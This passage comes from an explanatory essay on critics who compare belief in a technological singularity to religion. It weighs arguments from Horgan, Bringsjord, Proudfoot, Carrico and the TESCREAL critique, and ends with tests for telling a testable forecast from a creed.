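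His main argument was that people who expected a singularity gave technical reasons, and a critic had to show that these were inadequate before proposing religious fervour as the explanation. Humans had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, but the Wright brothers still managed to fly. Similarly, an old wish to live forever does not show that nobody can fulfil it.

The Wright brothers are a selective example, since people have also long wanted perpetual motion machines and nobody has built one. How long people have wanted something is therefore weak evidence of whether engineers can build it, and finding out requires examining the proposed machine. This supports Yudkowsky's demand for substantive criticism, which some later critics met. Thorstad, for example, cited the falling productivity of research as an argument against an intelligence explosion.

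A critic can still reply that the origin of a belief affects how much other people should trust it. Suppose ten friends recommend a restaurant whose owner turns out to be paying them all. The food may be excellent, but their praise is no longer evidence of it. If religious hopes would have drawn people to believe in the singularity whether or not it was likely, then the number and enthusiasm of its believers should not persuade anyone, though this would not affect the strength of the reasons they give.

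Yudkowsky answered the complaint about collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" The institute was a small research organisation that hoped to build a safe superhuman AI. But Hughes meant political action, and a few researchers trying to save the world are not a substitute for it. Hughes later called their project "messianic".

The two accusations are awkward to make against the same people. If believers who wait for a singularity resemble people waiting for the Second Coming, and believers who work on it resemble messiahs, then nothing believers do could count against the comparison. Hughes could reply that he meant different groups, but he would still need to describe a way of expecting superhuman AI that he would not call religious.

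### The wish to escape death

The science journalist John Horgan made the charge most bluntly, in the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum that also carried Hanson's article. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the issue, explains that the editors mostly looked for contributors who had neither embraced nor rejected "singularity dogma". Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and thought it distracted scientists and engineers from real problems. He attributed its appeal to a longing for transcendence. The singularity promises an escape from death, and people readily believe what comforts them, so its popularity is poor evidence that it will happen.

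Kurzweil seems to fit this description. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, and for years he took well over a hundred pills a day in the hope of living that long. Meghan O'Gieblyn's Guardian essay *God in the Machine* describes how she was drawn to his ideas after losing her evangelical faith. She reports that he and many other transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, although they sometimes write about "transcendence" and "eternal life".

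Cancer researchers also want people to live longer, and nobody counts this against their results. Sceptics have motives too, and a writer who is proud of resisting hype may dismiss a good argument because of the people associated with it. The science writer Carl Zimmer, reporting for Scientific American on a 2009 conference about the singularity in New York, admitted that its promise of a "technorapture" seemed designed to bring out the worst in people like him.

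If the fear of death affects forecasts, forecasters should tend to place the singularity shortly before they expect to die, so the old should give nearer dates than the young. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. Forecasters of all ages often put it 15 to 25 years away. That is a reason to distrust the dates, but it suggests that people choose a comfortable distance from the present rather than a date based on when they expect to die.

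Hanson was born in 1959 and would be about 116 in 2075, the later of the two dates he gave in 2008, so a wish to see the event himself is unlikely to explain that date. But he does have a personal stake in the future, because he has arranged for a company to freeze his body when he dies.

Horgan also argued on scientific grounds that nobody would upload a mind for a very long time, because neuroscientists did not know how the brain's electrical signals represent thoughts and memories. As of December 2026, no one has uploaded a human brain. This argument applies to Hanson, who expected the cheapest intelligent machines to be uploads. It is much weaker against forecasts of AI in general, since developers have built very capable AI without learning how the brain stores a memory.

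### Belief that outruns the evidence

The philosophers Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared the singularity with miracles in a chapter of 2012. They did not claim that it would never happen, only that people who believed in it had no good reason to. Their argument has four steps:

1. The singularity is a momentous event that nobody has observed and that lies far from the present, like the miracles that Christians believe in.
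2. A rational person believes in such an event because of either a strong argument from secure premises or good observations.
3. Believers in the singularity have neither.
4. They are therefore *fideists*, people who believe on faith.

To support the third step, they attacked the premise that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. The premise isn't certain, because it is logically possible that human brains compute things no ordinary computer can. If they do, AI that runs on ordinary computers will never match a person.

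Few people thought the singularity was certain, and a forecast can be useful even if its premises are uncertain. For example, someone might give human-level AI an 80% chance, superhuman AI a 70% chance if human-level AI exists, and runaway improvement a 50% chance after that. The chance of all three is then 28%, which is high enough for a government to plan for, though too low to treat as a matter of faith.

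The editors printed Vinge's reply with the chapter. He agreed that pure reasoning could not establish the singularity, but thought such reasoning was not much use for anything outside mathematics. Since nobody can run experiments on the future, he recommended his usual approach of considering scenarios and watching for warning signs. He thought some of the people involved might have an element of faith, as entrepreneurs do, and that this was fine. Without it, he said, there would be fewer failures, but many wonderful inventions would come later or never.

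The critics had also complained that no believer could explain how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. Vinge suggested starting with a program that passes a Turing test, then running it much faster. The critics proposed their own milestone, a machine that can write a program from a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge liked it and suspected that the computers of 2012 could already do this. AI models now do it routinely. People who expect human-level AI today can therefore cite much evidence that was missing in 2012, although this evidence of capable machines is not evidence of runaway growth in intelligence.

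The critics could answer that anyone who was certain in 2012 was unreasonable even if events prove him right, just as winning doesn't show that a gambler knew the number. That is a fair criticism of believers who were certain, and perhaps of Hanson's confident version of May 2000, but not of the cautious version he wrote that December.

Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher, focused on immortality in a chapter of the same book. Many singularity enthusiasts think that a person is a pattern of information, so preserving the pattern preserves the person. If a clinic scanned Anna and started two uploads from the scan, both would remember her childhood and have an equal claim to be her. But they could not both be Anna, because they would be two people and she was one. If the clinic had started only the first upload, that upload would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how the absence of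 a second could make it Anna rather than a copy. Proudfoot concluded that people who expect to survive as software are relying on faith.

Some philosophers reply that Anna should be content if somebody with her memories and character carries on, because survival in the ordinary sense is not what matters. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot that belief in software immortality closely resembles belief in an afterlife, but he thought fine distinctions about identity made no practical difference.

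Whether an upload is the same person as the original makes no difference to an economic forecast. An employer who rents an upload of a worker named Anna cares whether it can do her job, and output will grow by the same amount whether the upload is Anna or a stranger with her skills. Proudfoot's argument therefore applies to Kurzweil's hope of living forever but not to Hanson's growth models, and she did not claim that it refuted the singularity itself.

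### What the belief does for a movement and an industry

Other critics focus more on the belief's effects than on its origins. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology, which turns practical questions about medicine or computers into promises of superintelligence, endless life and unlimited wealth. He thought such promises drew people away from democratic politics.

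Carrico's blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007) drew a long exchange on whether the movement was a cult. A commenter using the name "Utilitarian" listed Carrico's claims and agreed with several, including that enthusiasts gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism. On the charge of religion, he pointed out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reasons, although only antibiotics work. He concluded that "Analysis of substance seems unavoidable."

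Another commenter, "jimf", answered that nobody inside the movement was doing an impartial analysis, because it was a cult. His best evidence was a 2004 mailing-list message in which a programmer accused himself of having almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. Nobody else on the list seemed to find this ridiculous. "Utilitarian" replied that a cult, as jimf had defined it, needs a leader whom nobody may challenge. He said that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Moravec and others criticised one another's ideas, and that he could not identify a single guru.

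The Extropians' arguments of 1998 support his reply, since hardly any claim on that list went unchallenged. But the story of the programmer is still worrying, because a group can argue constantly about details while sharing an assumption that outsiders would laugh at. The remedy is to have outsiders check that assumption.

Commenters in *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)* had a similar dispute. One argued that religion is a set of practices as well as beliefs, such as studying sacred texts, correcting members who stray and giving money to leaders. Another listed ten parallels between transhumanism and the Abrahamic religions, with a friendly AI as God, frozen bodies awaiting resurrection, and Yudkowsky's essays as scripture. Others asked what would follow if they accepted the label. Part of the second commenter's answer was that schools should treat transhumanism like any other religion.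 After a discussion of Confucianism, he conceded that a definition of religion narrow enough to exclude Confucianism would also exclude transhumanism.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a more political case in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider closely linked: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, they trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and find in them the same mixture of utopia and apocalypse as in religion. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

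Other critics have developed this argument since. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) holds that stories of salvation and catastrophe make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that such visions let technology billionaires treat the growth of their companies as a moral duty. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines how AI executives write and speak, and finds a belief that technology is the best way to solve any problem, which sometimes becomes a "quasi-religious faith". Put together, their case is roughly this:

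1. People who expect AGI to save or destroy humanity think that nothing else matters as much.
2. They therefore give money, attention and authority to the few companies that claim to be able to build it safely.
3. Present harms and ordinary democratic decisions then seem unimportant.
4. The owners of those companies benefit, so the public should distrust the story.

This is a good reason to look closely at what executives say, but it can't show that the story is false. Drug companies profit when people fear a disease, and the disease may still be dangerous. The belief also doesn't always lead people away from politics. In 2023 Yudkowsky, by then convinced that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called for governments to take authority away from AI companies through an international agreement to stop them from training ever larger models.

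Critics reply that even warnings of catastrophe help to justify leaving AGI in the hands of a few, as *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues. This seems right about an executive who warns of disaster and then asks for money to build AGI first, but it does not fit someone who wants nobody to build it. Readers can tell the two apart by asking who would hold more power if everyone took their advice.

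The grouping of seven movements is also too broad to settle much about a particular forecast. Hanson and Clemmensen were both on the Extropians' list, yet they disagreed about whether such forecasts were possible. Even if their ideas shared roots in eugenics, that would not make either of them right or wrong.

One part of the complaint does apply to Hanson. If a forecaster extends a growth curve without asking what governments or voters might do, readers may conclude that nobody can change the outcome. Kurzweil encourages this conclusion when he stresses that computing kept improving through wars and depressions. Hanson's growth modes also leave out politics. But his model of machine intelligence leaves more for voters to decide, because its result depends on who owns the capital when wages collapse.

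### Telling a forecast from a creed

The critics' arguments suggest three checks on forecasters. Forecasters should state their assumptions so that others can replace the ones they doubt. They should also give a date or some other result that could show the forecast was wrong. If the forecast fails, they should change its assumptions or become less confident in them.

Revision is the hardest of these to judge, because believers in a failed prophecy also change their dates. A forecaster who revises a date should also lose some confidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 gave the singularity an 80% chance of arriving within 40 years, with every year equally likely. After 26 years without one, 28 of the 80 percentage points remain, alongside the 20 points for "later or never". The chance that it will arrive by 2040 has therefore fallen to 28 in 48, or about 58%. Encouraging news about AI could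 raise the figure again, but a forecaster who still reports 80% should identify that news.

| Forecast | Are the assumptions stated? | Can it fail? | What happened after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | Yes, with data and equations | Hardly, since "within a century" became "the next few centuries" | He published each revision and became less certain |
| Kurzweil's curves | Mostly, but the billionfold threshold is arbitrary | Yes, in 2019, 2029 and 2045 | He kept the later dates and graded his own record generously |
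| Vinge's dates | Partly, since he had no estimate for software | Yes, in 2023 and 2030 | He stood by the wider range |
| Yudkowsky's views of 1998 | Partly | Yes for the dates, no for the claim that the outcome would be good | He dropped the claim and marked his early essays as obsolete |

Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions shows why someone else should grade them. A forecaster who decides for himself whether a vague prediction came true will seldom find that he needs to revise anything. In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half of them false. The two sets cover different years, though, so the later one may have been harder.

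Yudkowsky had sounded the most religious of anyone on the list, but he revised his views the most. In 1998 he expected superhuman minds to find the right morality by themselves. Within a few years he had decided that they would be dangerous unless their designers took great care, and he reorganised his work around that conclusion. He changed his mind because he found a mistake in his own argument, which is seldom why a religious creed changes.

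Hanson is strongest on assumptions and weakest on dates. Nobody alive will see whether a forecast for the next few centuries comes true, so people have to judge it by the parts they can check now, such as growth since 2000. His preferred curve got that growth wrong. A claim that the future is unknowable cannot be checked even in part.

A forecast can pass these tests and still be wrong. Von Foerster's population equation had clear assumptions and an exact date, but it incorrectly predicted that the human population would become infinite on that date.
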